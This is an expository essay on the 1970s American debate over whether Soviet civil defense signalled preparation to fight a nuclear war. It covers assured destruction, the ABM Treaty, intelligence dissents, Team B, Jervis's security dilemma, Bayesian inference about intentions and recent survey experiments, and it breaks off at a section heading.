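# The Soviet civil defense alarm of the 1970s and the reading of societal resilience as war preparation

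## Why protecting civilians looked like preparing for war

Civil defense means measures such as shelters, evacuation and training that reduce the harm an attack does to people and the economy. Both superpowers ran civil defense programs during the Cold War, and the Soviet program was much larger. In the mid-1970s, many American officials and analysts concluded that Soviet shelters, evacuation plans and factory protection were part of a plan to fight and win a nuclear war. Other officials who read the same secret files thought Soviet leaders were hedging against attack by a nuclear-armed enemy. The dispute lasted about ten years and extended to arms control.

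The Americans who worried about Soviet civil defense were reasoning from a theory of how nuclear weapons keep the peace. In that theory, the safety of one side's civilians directly affects the other side's security. Shelters and machinery buried under earth could therefore seem threatening, even though they could not attack anyone.

### Assured destruction and the defense of cities

The theory's central term is assured destruction. Robert McNamara, then the American Secretary of Defense, defined it in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967) as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike. A Soviet first strike against American missiles, bombers and submarines would miss some of them, above all the submarines at sea. The surviving weapons would then fall on Soviet cities, whose people are unprotected, and ruin the country. A Soviet leader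 who can see this has every reason to hold back. When an American president faces the same prospect from the Soviet side, assured destruction is mutual. In 1967 the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty called this an "unpleasant code by which to live", though one that had worked (National Security Archive, 2021).

McNamara said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each (the explosive force of a million tons of TNT), and that 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The margin was deliberately wide because McNamara wanted planners to be conservative about an enemy's intentions as well as its capabilities, and to assume a "worst plausible case".

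The damage that retaliation does depends, roughly, on four quantities multiplied together:

weapons on hand × share that survives the first strike × share that gets through defenses × harm done by each weapon that arrives

Suppose, with invented fractions, that a Soviet first strike destroyed half of the 2,200 weapons and Soviet defenses stopped a quarter of the rest. Then 825 would arrive, about twice McNamara's 400. If the cities had been evacuated beforehand and each weapon killed half as many people, those 825 would kill about as many as 412 would have killed with the cities full. This arithmetic is crude. The first weapons go to the biggest cities, so deaths do not rise in proportion to the number of weapons, and the retaliating side can add weapons or aim them differently. But it shows how evacuation could weaken the American threat of retaliation without stopping any American weapons.

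Damage limitation is the strategists' term for any effort to reduce the harm a nuclear attack would do. A country can destroy enemy weapons before they leave the ground, or build active defenses (interceptors that shoot down incoming bombers or missiles). It can also rely on passive defense, which covers shelters, evacuation and industrial hardening (protecting factories and machines against blast, fire and debris). None of these measures is unique to aggressors. According to the Pentagon synopsis *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, McNamara also wanted American forces that could limit damage to the United States and its allies if deterrence failed by accident or miscalculation.

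Damage limitation is most useful to the side that strikes first. An attacker chooses the date, so it can evacuate its cities the week before, and it faces only the weapons its strike failed to destroy. A country under surprise attack has no time to evacuate beforehand and faces everything the enemy chose to send. An American observer could therefore see Soviet plans to evacuate cities as preparation to survive retaliation for a Soviet first strike. A Soviet planner who feared an American strike would have wanted many of the same preparations. This is an example of what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer make another less safe, or make it feel less safe.

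The two governments first disagreed about this over missile defense. By 1967 the Soviet Union was deploying an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system. McNamara opposed a heavy American one because he thought Moscow would add enough offensive weapons to cancel it, which he called an "action-reaction phenomenon" in a speech (*U.S. Department of Defense Press Release*, University of Toronto copy). That June, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, he had made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who did not accept it. According to a paper on the summit by Benjamin Read, the State Department's executive secretary, Kosygin replied that tension came from offensive weapons, not ABMs. He may have been bargaining, since he also wanted Vietnam and the Middle East settled first, but his answer fits a government that regarded defense as innocent.

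American officials had already misjudged one Soviet defense. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had cited intelligence on the ambiguous "Tallinn" system as proof of hostile intent and a reason to build an American ABM. According to the Department of State's documentary history, analysts with more information concluded that Tallinn was weak and no major threat to assured destruction.

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defenses. It allowed each side two sites, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each (Department of State, 1972). The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* quotes Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, telling members of Congress that limiting defenses also reduced the incentive to keep deploying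 offensive systems. The treaty made it policy to leave each population exposed to the other side's missiles.

The ABM Treaty did not cover civil defense. It applied to systems that "counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory", and shelters do not intercept missiles. Verification was probably another reason. Each side was to check compliance with its own satellites and other technical means, which can detect a launcher or a large radar but not a training course or a plan to evacuate Kiev by train. When Carter administration officials considered talks on civil defense, a White House paper that Aaron (1977) circulated to the agencies, *US-Soviet Civil Defense Working Group*, warned that the two sides would first have to sort out their definitions. Washington used the term "civil emergency preparedness" for what Soviet officials called civil defense, and some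 of it was equally useful in an earthquake.

After 1972, passive defense was one of the few forms of population protection that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had agreed to limit, and only the Soviet Union was working at it seriously.

### The Soviet program and the American one

The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1976) is an Interagency Intelligence Memorandum, a joint assessment by American intelligence agencies with dissents recorded in the text. It traces the program to the years between the world wars. In 1932 the Soviet government set up a civilian agency called Local Air Defense, probably out of concern about long-range bombers. Soviet leaders still rated the program poor on the eve of the Second World War. During the war the authorities evacuated the people and industry of entire cities, while civil defense units disarmed bombs and rebuilt factories. That experience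 gave the government enough reason to plan evacuations, even if it did not believe it could win a nuclear war.

Soviet civil defense declined after 1945 and revived in the mid-1950s, as nuclear weapons and the means to deliver them exposed the whole country to attack. A decree of July 1961 created a national organization, Civil Defense of the USSR, under Marshal Vasily Chuykov, who also commanded the ground forces. The organization became part of the Ministry of Defense in 1971. Colonel General Alexander Altunin took it over in mid-1972 with the rank of deputy minister, and from then on Americans saw generals running a program to protect civilians.

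Soviet civil defense had three tasks. The first was to keep the leadership alive and in control, with bunkers in the cities and relocation sites outside them. The second was to keep the economy going by hardening plants, storing reserves and protecting essential workers, who would sleep at dispersal sites within daily commuting distance of their factories. The third was to protect everybody else, mainly by moving them up to 300 kilometers from likely targets. The agencies ranked the tasks in that order based on the preparations they saw, because Soviet writings were unclear about priorities. A 1970 Soviet textbook put the population first, but a 1974 article by Altunin named the basic aims as the work of government, the success of the armed forces and the functioning of the economy. Readers who suspected the Soviets of preparing for war had good reason to focus on Altunin's list.

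The American program looked weak by comparison. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment (1979), described decades of indecision. After the Berlin crisis of 1961, the president proposed fallout shelters for the entire population, but the government authorized only surveying, marking and stocking existing buildings. It bought survival supplies in the early 1960s and let them expire. The office concluded that "no one at all" thought the country had an effective civil defense. The National Security Council's *Civil Defense Overview Report Summary*, from about 1978, put federal spending at $140 million a year and the cost of duplicating the Soviet program in the United States at about $2 billion. That ratio of fourteen to one somewhat overstates the Soviet effort, since about three quarters of the $2 billion was personnel costs, and American pay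 was high.

The two programs were also becoming more alike. When the CIA compared them in *Comparison of US and USSR Civil Defense Programs* (1969), most American plans centered on shelters, while Soviet plans relied more on evacuation. By the later 1970s, American officials were planning to evacuate cities in a crisis, which they called crisis relocation, and Soviet officials were putting more emphasis on urban shelters. Hardly anyone took the American plans as a sign that the United States meant to start a war, though the plans had so little funding that they gave Soviet leaders less to fear.

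### Chronology, 1972 to 1986

- May 1972: Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev sign the ABM Treaty.
- January 1976: Paul Nitze, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, writes in *Foreign Affairs* that "meticulously planned civil defense" marks a Soviet readiness to wage nuclear war, an argument retold in *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the book *America's Cold Warrior*.
- Late 1976: The intelligence agencies finish their first detailed review since 1970, while Team B, a panel of outside experts whom the CIA had invited to challenge its estimates, takes a darker view of Soviet aims.
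- March 1977: Cyrus Vance, Jimmy Carter's Secretary of State, raises civil defense in Moscow, and Soviet leaders agree to consider a working group.
- 1977: T. K. Jones, an analyst at the aircraft maker Boeing, publishes calculations of how many Soviet lives evacuation and shelters would save.
- December 1977: The agencies complete a longer memorandum, which they still regarded as the major comprehensive study when they updated it in the CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1986).
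- July 1978: The CIA releases an unclassified study.
- December 1978: The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the American government's arms control office, publishes a much more skeptical one.
- December 1983: The agencies examine how Soviet leaders would survive and govern, in the CIA's *Soviet Wartime Management* (1983).
- February 1986: The agencies issue their update, with the State Department dissenting.

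### Three questions under one name

Samuel Huntington, a political scientist on Carter's National Security Council staff, read a draft of the 1977 memorandum. He predicted in a memo to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, that both "the alarmists and the relaxers" would find support in the memorandum (Huntington 1977, *Principal Findings and Political Implications of Interagency Study of Soviet Civil Defense*). Both could find it because people were arguing about three things at once: what the Soviets had built, whether it would work, and what it was for.

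Intelligence agencies relied on satellites and émigrés to learn what the Soviets had built. By 1976 they had found command bunkers, several hundred underground structures at industrial plants and 36 bunkered grain stores. They had never seen a classified Soviet civil defense plan, and they complained that Western writers often mistook the public manuals for one.

Whether civil defense would work depended mostly on how much warning the Soviets had. In 1976 the agencies tentatively judged that, with time to evacuate, the Soviets could hold prompt casualties (people killed or injured by the immediate effects of the attack, not by later hunger or disease) to a small percentage of the urban population. With minimal warning, they thought, casualties in the cities would be very high. Soviet leaders' behavior, however, would depend on how well they themselves expected civil defense to work. The agencies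 guessed that the Soviet assessment was "not a highly optimistic one". The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that outsiders did not know.

American intelligence agencies largely agreed on the facts about the Soviet program but disagreed about its purpose. The intelligence chiefs of the Army, Navy and Air Force accepted that the 1976 memorandum accurately summarized the information, but they dissented from its conclusions. They believed that the Soviets wanted to be able to fight and survive a nuclear war, and that civil defense was essential to that capability. The State Department's intelligence bureau, working from the same memorandum, saw the program as a "prudent hedge" against attack by a nuclear-armed adversary. An earlier American intelligence study, *Civil Defense in the Soviet Union*, held that the program also served a domestic purpose, which was to instill patriotism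 and discipline at a time when the regime feared liberal influences.

A single piece of evidence could support opposite interpretations. Soviet writers had come to expect that a nuclear war might begin with little warning, and the emphasis on city shelters grew accordingly. The agencies thought this might reflect fear of a surprise attack, and might also reflect an expectation that the Soviet Union would itself attack with little preparation under some circumstances.

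Those alarmed by the Soviet program reasoned that because the Soviets had built so much, they must believe it would work, and must therefore be willing to risk a war. Neither conclusion follows, since people buy insurance that they do not expect to save them from every loss. Skeptics made a similar mistake when they concluded that because civil defense could not prevent catastrophe, it could not matter. Some of the analysts whom the National Security Council surveyed held this view, arguing that civil defense had never influenced a decision in any past crisis. Others pointed out that a program that would fail could still be dangerous if it gave leaders the illusion that they could limit the destruction.

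Even with better counts, the agencies disagreed about how Soviet leaders viewed their civil defense program. In the 1986 memorandum, most agencies held that those leaders saw it as an advantage over the United States. The State Department still found no indication that they thought it made more than a marginal contribution to Soviet strength.

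## When protection is evidence of planned attack: theory and experiments

To infer the Soviet Union's motive from a count of its bunkers, an analyst needs a theory of which kinds of state build them. Political scientists were working on such a theory in the same years.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked when the steps that make one state safer most reduce the safety of others. This problem rarely arises in private life, where a householder can put bars on the windows without making the neighbors less safe. But Britain between the world wars needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and such a navy could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade. Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, told the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. He may well have meant it,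 but the navy had these capabilities whatever he intended.

Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether offense or defense has the advantage, which he divided into a question about money and a question about timing. The first is how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb an attack.

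The money question matters mostly in arms races. If defense is cheap enough, each side can answer an increase with one half its size. A first increase of 100 then leads to one of 50, then 25, and the total never passes 200. If each answer has to be larger than the last, the total grows without limit. The timing question matters in crises. When striking first brings a large advantage, even a government that wants peace may attack once it thinks war is coming.

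The other variable is whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can show that it is peaceful by buying only defensive forces, and a state that starts buying offensive ones gives warning. In practice the distinction is imperfect, because attackers also use defenses. Jervis noted that criminals wear bulletproof vests as well as policemen, and that Hitler built a line of forts just as the French did. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once those forts were finished, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could not enter Germany and would change their foreign policies. Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 would have been impossible without air defenses covering the battlefield. In both cases defenses made it safer for an army to attack, and the alarmed argument about Soviet shelters has the same form.

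Combining the two variables gives four worlds. When attacking is easier than defending and offensive weapons look like defensive ones, peaceful states behave like aggressors. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to this. For most of history the weapons have looked alike but defending has been easier, so peaceful states could usually keep themselves secure. When attacking is easier but requires distinctive weapons, states are in danger but get some warning. The safest world is one where defending is easier and defensive weapons can be recognized.

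### Why city defenses count as offensive

Nuclear weapons reversed this classification. Between the wars, most statesmen regarded weapons that threatened civilians as offensive. Under assured destruction, where each side's safety depends on being able to destroy the other after absorbing a first strike, Jervis classed a missile aimed at a city as defensive. Its owner can credibly threaten to fire it only in response to an attack on itself or its closest allies. A government that could protect its own cities could strike, or threaten to, and expect to survive the retaliation.

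Jervis therefore put city defenses, passive as well as active, in the same class as highly accurate warheads, and the hardening of missile sites among the purely defensive measures. By his reasoning, a rival should worry about city shelters but find hardened missile sites reassuring.

He touched on the Soviet case only briefly. He wrote that there was some evidence that the Russians were not satisfied with deterrence and wanted to regain the ability to defend themselves, and that this would create a severe dilemma "even if not inspired by aggressive designs". The classification concerns what protection would allow a state to do and leaves open why the state wants it. It also assumes that the protection works. If a shelter program saves millions of people but still leaves the country in ruins, the population is still hostage. An observer who calls the program offensive has assumed that the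 shelters would protect people well enough to change this, which depends on blast and warning time.

Part of Jervis's argument supports a less alarming reading of resilience. He argued that states that can survive a surprise attack can wait, and need not react to the first ambiguous sign of threat. By that reasoning, better protection should have made the Soviet Union less quick to react in a crisis. But if a state can survive a war with little damage, other states have little to threaten it with if it misbehaves. Jervis thought the best situation was one in which a state suffers little if others cheat it but loses a great deal if cooperation breaks down completely. For civil defense, that would mean enough protection to survive an accident or a small attack, but too little to make a large war bearable. It is hard to build exactly that much protection, and even harder to convince a rival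 that one has built no more.

Jervis also offered an explanation for why a government building defenses tends to miss the problem. In a passage on anti-submarine warfare, he wrote that a state that knows it would not expand even if its cities were safe is likely to believe that its rival does not feel threatened. One would expect such a government to give the answer Kosygin gave McNamara at Glassboro, that tension came from offensive weapons, but one would expect the same answer from a government hiding aggressive intentions.

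### Motives, and the case for planning without them

In *Fear Factor* (2024), the political scientist Charles Glaser distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The standard prescription for a greedy state is to deter it by building up military advantages and communicating resolve. Choosing a policy toward an insecure state is harder, because the same measures can make it more afraid. In a passage that the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo quotes in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Glaser adds that a buildup can convince a rival that the state is inherently more dangerous than the rival had believed, and in particular that it wants to expand for reasons other than security. A protective program can therefore do harm both by weakening the rival's threat of retaliation and by changing the rival's view of the state's motives.

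The opposing school holds that governments should plan against what a rival can do, because they cannot know what it wants. John Mearsheimer, its best-known advocate, wrote that states must "assume the worst" about one another's intentions. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Sebastian Rosato argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and almost always compete because of it, and he tests this claim against the record from 1871 to 1990.

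There were good reasons to be wary of Soviet shelters even if Brezhnev's government built them out of fear. A bolder government could inherit them, and Jervis himself conceded that leaders cannot bind their successors. New weapons take years to build, so a government that waits for proof of hostile intent may respond too late. Underestimating a threat has also had terrible results. British leaders in the 1930s were disposed to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views about how the First World War began. Jervis, whose theory encourages that kind of sympathy, wrote that their policy "helped destroy Europe".

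The argument works well as advice about planning. If a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 50, it is worth buying whenever the chance of the danger is above 2 percent. An American planner could therefore want more warheads on submarines to offset Soviet shelters while thinking a Soviet attack very unlikely. But the planner would learn nothing about Soviet intentions by buying them.

A worst-case reading goes further by basing policy on the most threatening explanation that fits a rival's conduct. People who do this for years tend to forget that they chose that explanation. The calculation also omits that the danger grows if the rival takes the precaution as a sign of greed. Rosato would presumably answer that the rival will compete anyway. The ABM Treaty is some evidence against him, though Jervis, who cited it as a success, admitted that such treaties had been rare.

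### How much should a shelter program change anyone's mind?

Diagnostic evidence is evidence much more likely under one hypothesis about a rival's intentions than under the other. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, makes this exact:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the rival plans war ÷ chance of the evidence if it is only cautious)

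Suppose an analyst believes there is a 10 percent chance that a rival is planning war, or odds of 1 to 9, and then learns that the rival has a standing shelter program. Suppose also that a state planning war would have such a program 90 percent of the time, and a merely cautious state 60 percent of the time. The program is then 1.5 times as likely if the rival is planning war, so the odds rise to 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 14 percent. If the analyst had instead seen the rival suddenly empty its cities, which a state planning war would do 80 percent of the time and a cautious state 2 percent, the evidence would be 40 times as likely from a state planning war. The odds would rise to 40 to 9, a probability of about 82 percent.

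These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Every row of the table starts from the same 10 percent, but changing one input can greatly change the answer.

| What the analyst sees and assumes | Chance if planning war | Chance if only cautious | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing shelters | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Standing shelters, which cautious states rarely build | 90% | 10% | 50% |
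| Standing shelters, which cautious states build just as often | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Sudden evacuation in a calm period | 80% | 2% | 82% |
| Sudden evacuation in a crisis, when a cautious state also fears attack | 80% | 40% | 18% |

The shelter rows differ only in how likely a cautious state is to build shelters, and most of the American dispute can be described as a disagreement about that likelihood. Both camps could accept that a Soviet Union bent on war would build shelters. The State Department's analysts, who called the program a "prudent hedge", were in effect assuming that a cautious state was likely to build them too. The military intelligence chiefs' conclusion makes more sense if that likelihood was low. An American who used the United States as the model of a cautious state would also have assumed a low likelihood, because the United States had built so few shelters.

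The starting belief also matters. An analyst who begins at 40 percent ends at 50 after learning of the same standing shelters. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same evidence and still reach very different estimates.

A large number of reports can seem to be much stronger evidence than it is. If five reports, on shelters, manuals, drills, grain stores and a general's appointment, are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, together they raise the probability of a planned attack from 10 percent to 46 percent. But if all five follow from one decision to have a civil defense program, they amount to one piece of evidence, and the probability should be close to 14 percent.

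An analyst also has to count the evidence against a planned attack. If the evacuation figures describe what each kind of state would do in a given month, then a month without an evacuation should lower the belief that a state is an aggressor from 10 percent to about 2 percent. That drop seems too large, because an aggressor that has not yet picked a date has no reason to empty its cities. The 80 percent figure applies only just before an attack. Evidence as strong as an evacuation therefore comes late, and for most of the Cold War analysts had to work with weak evidence.

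### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

Few officials work through Bayes's rule. Yarhi-Milo studied which signs they use to judge an adversary's intentions, comparing the Carter administration, the second Reagan administration and the British government facing Nazi Germany. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. In each case she checked whether views of the adversary's intentions changed when its military forces changed or when it took a costly action, such as an invasion or a treaty, and what reasons people gave at the time.

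The intelligence agencies and the leaders judged Soviet intentions from different evidence. American intelligence estimates relied on military strength. In one from 1978, analysts expected assertive Soviet behavior to persist as long as Moscow saw Western strength declining and its own increasing. The CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau saw the Soviet Union as opportunistic, while the military agencies saw it as expansionist, but all of them argued from capabilities. Yarhi-Milo argues that agencies spend most of their effort tracking forces, so they use what they know best to judge intentions, which they find hardest to assess. George Tenet, a later director of the CIA, said that intelligence is "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them".

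She also found that the estimates were circular in a way that matters for civil defense. They projected future Soviet forces from assumptions about Soviet intentions, then inferred intentions from the projected forces.

Carter and his advisers paid more attention to Soviet conduct. In February 1978 Brzezinski gave the president a table that sorted Soviet behavior into benign, neutral and malignant, and did not mention military capabilities. He came to see Soviet involvement in Africa as part of a larger design, while Vance thought the Soviets were exploiting opportunities there. The invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 changed Carter's view dramatically, partly because he felt betrayed by Brezhnev, whom he had met that June. Vance called the invasion an aberration and did not change his opinion. When Brzezinski wrote to Carter that Soviet defense programs were approaching a war-fighting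 capability, he added that "we do not know why the Soviets are doing this", which was more careful than much of the public debate.

Two of Yarhi-Milo's findings fit poorly with Jervis's and Glaser's arguments. Leaders' conclusions depended little on whether the adversary's weapons were offensive or defensive. Costly gestures of reassurance also did not reassure everyone. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, was unmoved by Gorbachev's concessions and by the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan. Mearsheimer's position does not describe the civilian leaders well either, since they did not simply assume the worst from military strength. Yarhi-Milo did not try to judge who was right about Soviet aims, but her study suggests that a shelter program will alarm agencies before presidents, because agencies can count shelters and presidents take little interest in them.

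### Experiments in the United States and China

Historians can learn from archives what officials wrote, but not what those officials would have thought if one fact had been different. Researchers can test this kind of question with survey experiments, at least for ordinary people, by varying one detail at random and comparing the answers. Recent experiments concern the United States and China, and none is about shelters.

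In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek report an experiment in China and the United States that studied each public's view of the other. They found the thinking that Jervis described, in which people fail to realize how their own country's defensive actions look to the other side. It was especially pronounced among Chinese respondents. They also tested the usual remedy, asking people to take the other side's perspective. This changed which policies people preferred, but it often made them favor escalation, and the direction of the change depended on their prior beliefs. People who already think the rival is hostile will imagine hostile intentions when they take its perspective.

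The evidence on this remedy is mixed. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), an analysis of survey and experimental data from the same two countries, reports that perspective-taking reduces support for escalation and that nationalism increases it.

Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested Jervis's variable more directly. They ran parallel experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted some respondents to consider facts that ought to calm them: that offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart, that the two economies depend on each other, that both sides have nuclear weapons, and that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these easily reduced the sense of threat. A government should therefore not expect to reassure a rival public much by explaining that its program is defensive.

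The general public does not write intelligence estimates, but Kertzer's analysis of 162 paired experimental treatments, given to both elites and ordinary citizens, found that political scientists overstate how much the two differ. Committees may not do better than individuals either. In a large group experiment by Kertzer, Carly Wayne and others (2025), groups initially rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did and then revised their ratings less when new information came in. Resolve differs from aggressive intent, but an interagency panel that settles early on a view of Soviet civil defense could plausibly be slow to revise it for the same reason.

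Experts in one country can also disagree about what a foreign program means, much as people in Washington did about the Soviet shelters. *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston 2026) reports a December 2022 survey of 1,270 American foreign policy experts and 1,931 members of the public about China's Belt and Road Initiative, a program of ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad that some analysts regard as preparation for military access. Respondents rated the threat from 0 to 6. They also read that China's foreign minister had called the worries overstated. They were randomly assigned to read that his reason was that China was forgiving debts, that everyone would gain, or that the United States did the same thing, or to read no reason. Lin and Ralston found only weak evidence of the supposed American consensus, both on how threatening China was and on how people interpreted its signals.

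### Four questions for a protective program

The theory and the experiments suggest four questions to ask about any program that protects people or industry, before deciding what it means.

1. *Would a purely defensive state do the same?* This is the disputed figure in the Bayesian example. Jervis observed that railways alarm a neighbor more when they have no commercial value, since only a military purpose is left to explain them. In January 1939 Neville Chamberlain asked what Germany could want with more arms when no combination of powers could attack it successfully, and he was right to ask. But states underestimate how much they menace others, so an observer should first consider what the rival has to be afraid of.

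2. *Does it work only for the side that chooses the date?* Jervis held that weapons and strategies that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. A week-long evacuation comes close to that description, but a basement that people can reach in minutes is useful to the victim of a surprise attack as well. The answer shows who could exploit the protection, which is a matter of capability.

3. *Can the rival offset it cheaply?* Here the comparison is between the cost of the protection and the cost of restoring the threat of retaliation. If a few more warheads would do it, the rival can stay safe without ever settling the question of motive. If the offset is very expensive, an innocent program can still leave the rival in danger.

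4. *Can it be inspected or shared?* In theory, verified limits reassure because a state that plans to attack would not accept them. Sharing is more complicated under assured destruction, since two well-sheltered countries have both weakened the threat that restrains the other. Secrecy is poor evidence of aggression, because a frightened government also hides its command bunkers. An offer to open a program to inspection is better evidence of caution, provided that the inspectors can see the parts that matter.

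## What Soviet manuals and military writings said

Americans in the 1970s could not inspect Soviet civil defense, but they could read the manuals that Soviet publishers printed for students, factory managers and householders, and generals' accounts of the program in newspapers and military journals. Those who argued that Moscow was preparing to win a nuclear war drew heavily on these writings.

### Inside the manuals

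*Civil Defense* (Egorov, Shlyakhov and Alabin, 1973) taught college students how to keep people alive and factories running through a nuclear war. The 1970 Moscow edition had a print run of 500,000. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, prepared the translation. The writers estimated that a large unprotected city could lose 90 percent of its people in a missile attack, and that a "timely and complete" evacuation could cut the losses to several percent.

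Workers in essential plants would move with their families to villages no more than a four- or five-hour round trip from the plant. They would work in two 12-hour shifts, and if a bomb hit the plant, the off-duty shift would march in to rescue people and make repairs. Students learned how to fit a gas mask and build a shelter out of bundled reeds. City planners were to lay out wide avenues, green belts and reservoirs.

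Egorov and colleagues described a war in which the "imperialist" states attack Soviet cities to break morale and stop arms production. The book also had a political purpose. Party workers were to keep spirits up during the evacuation, and civil defense teachers had to be loyal to the Communist Party. This fits the older American finding that the program served to instill patriotism and discipline. Writers with that task had a reason to sound confident about survival, whatever they believed.

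The Oak Ridge editors knew that groups of untrained Americans had built shelters from the Soviet designs in a simulated crisis, within the 72 hours that Soviet planners allowed for evacuation. But the editors calculated that many of the shelters would become lethally hot if they were full for a day or more in warm weather. They concluded that the Soviet government had not thoroughly tested some of the designs it was asking tens of millions of people to rely on for survival.

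### Altunin and the rear

Soviet generals discussed civil defense as "protection of the rear". The CIA explained in its 1976 memorandum that they considered the rear in a nuclear war to be the entire country. *Shelters in Soviet War Survival Strategy* (Gouré, 1978) collected their statements for the Pentagon's civil defense agency. Altunin, the head of Soviet civil defense, wrote in 1973 that preparing the rear had become one of the "decisive strategic factors" in keeping the state working in wartime and ultimately in attaining victory. Marshal Andrei Grechko, the defense minister, wrote in 1975 that no country could conduct a war without a reliable home front.

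Gouré, a researcher at the University of Miami, also noticed a change in the manuals. Those published before 1973 listed evacuation first among the ways to protect people. Later ones put shelters first, gas masks and protective clothing next, and evacuation last. Altunin announced a new requirement to be ready to shelter the whole population, and later explained that this had been impossible before because shelters took so long to build.

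Gouré inferred from this that the Soviets must already have built a great many shelters, though a government may also give shelters top priority because it has far too few. Using Soviet publications and interviews with people who knew the program, he estimated that the shelters had room for 53 to 64 percent of the urban population. The CIA, which had satellite photographs, was more cautious. It judged that the hardened city shelters were mainly for essential personnel and did not estimate how many people they could hold.

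Soviet writers justified the new order by citing the risk of a surprise attack. Gouré added that shelters would make a Soviet first strike easier, because people can enter them without giving the warning that a 72-hour evacuation would. He was right about this advantage, but the change also suited a government that feared attack, as the intelligence agencies had recognized.

### From shelters to a strategy for winning

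Gouré had developed the wider argument in a 1974 book with Foy Kohler, a former American ambassador to Moscow, and Mose Harvey. Paul Nitze and Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, reached similar conclusions in 1976 and 1977. Their versions differ, but the reasoning they shared runs roughly as follows:

1. Soviet military writings express official policy, because censors check them and because Communist rulers cannot mislead their own officials without causing confusion.
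2. The writers treat nuclear war as a continuation of politics that a prepared country can win, and they treat protection of the rear as a condition of winning.
3. The government is spending heavily to build what the writers describe.
4. A government that accepted mutual assured destruction would not do this, since that doctrine requires it to leave its people exposed.
5. Soviet leaders therefore want to be able to fight, survive and win a nuclear war, and will take more risks as they get closer to that ability.

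Losing even several percent of the population would mean millions of dead. Pipes answered this objection in a 1977 article in *Commentary*, arguing that a country that had lost tens of millions of people since 1914 to wars, famine and purges would define "unacceptable damage" differently from the United States.

Nitze described how civil defense could benefit the Soviet Union without an all-out war. In his scenario, Soviet leaders could evacuate their cities, destroy much of the American missile force, and hold back enough weapons to threaten American cities. A president would then have to choose between giving in and retaliating, which would hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union. If both governments could foresee this, the Soviet Union might get its way in a crisis without firing anything. Podvig, in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), thinks that even a theoretical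 ability to carry out such an attack would probably have brought no tangible political gains, because the outcome was highly uncertain and the remaining American forces were formidable.

### What Team B wrote

Team B's report, in the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), has about two pages on civil defense. Pipes led the team, and Nitze and Kohler were on its advisory panel, so the team's agreement with their published views does not independently confirm those views.

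Most of those pages criticize the National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' joint assessments for policymakers. Team B found that the summaries of the estimates on Soviet defenses, which were all that most policymakers read, did not mention civil defense between 1966 and 1974. The 1974 summary included one reassuring sentence, that civil defense could not prevent "massive casualties" and economic breakdown. Team B knew of no serious study that supported this claim.

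The team interpreted this to mean that the Soviets had integrated civil defense with their other military programs so that they could fight a nuclear war and emerge with a viable society. It called the effort "an unmistakable clue" to Soviet doctrine. It also thought the timing was suspicious, because the new emphasis began around the time the Kremlin could foresee the ABM Treaty. The team reasoned that Soviet leaders expected to lose a race in missile defense to American technology but to win one in shelters and evacuation, where central control and a disciplined population would help them.

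The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The CIA's memorandum dated the program's shifts to both the late 1960s and the early 1970s, and found no crash program and no major change after about 1971. A cautious government that had just agreed to do without nationwide missile defenses would also have had reason to turn to shelters.

In its boldest forecast, Team B saw no reason to believe that the Soviets would fail to hold casualties to "an acceptable level" if their current efforts continued. In the CIA's *Briefing on NIE 11-3/8-75* (1975), by contrast, officials presenting the regular estimate told the president's intelligence advisers that the Soviets almost certainly could not prevent devastating retaliation during the next ten years.

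Team B made this forecast even though it had said at the outset that it would study what the Soviets were striving for and would not assess their chances of success. It offered little evidence for the forecast. A 1969 Soviet manual claimed that protection could reduce losses to between 5 and 8 percent of the urban population, and Team B added that analyses by the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, had found this feasible. Team B gave the Soviet goal as fewer than 10 million casualties. Gouré's shelter and cost figures imply about 160 million city dwellers, so losses of 5 to 8 percent would be 8 to 13 million people, and only the lower part of that range meets the goal. The manual's claim did not show that the Soviets could limit losses this far, which had to be estimated with casualty models such as T. K. Jones's.

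### Where the reasoning is open to doubt

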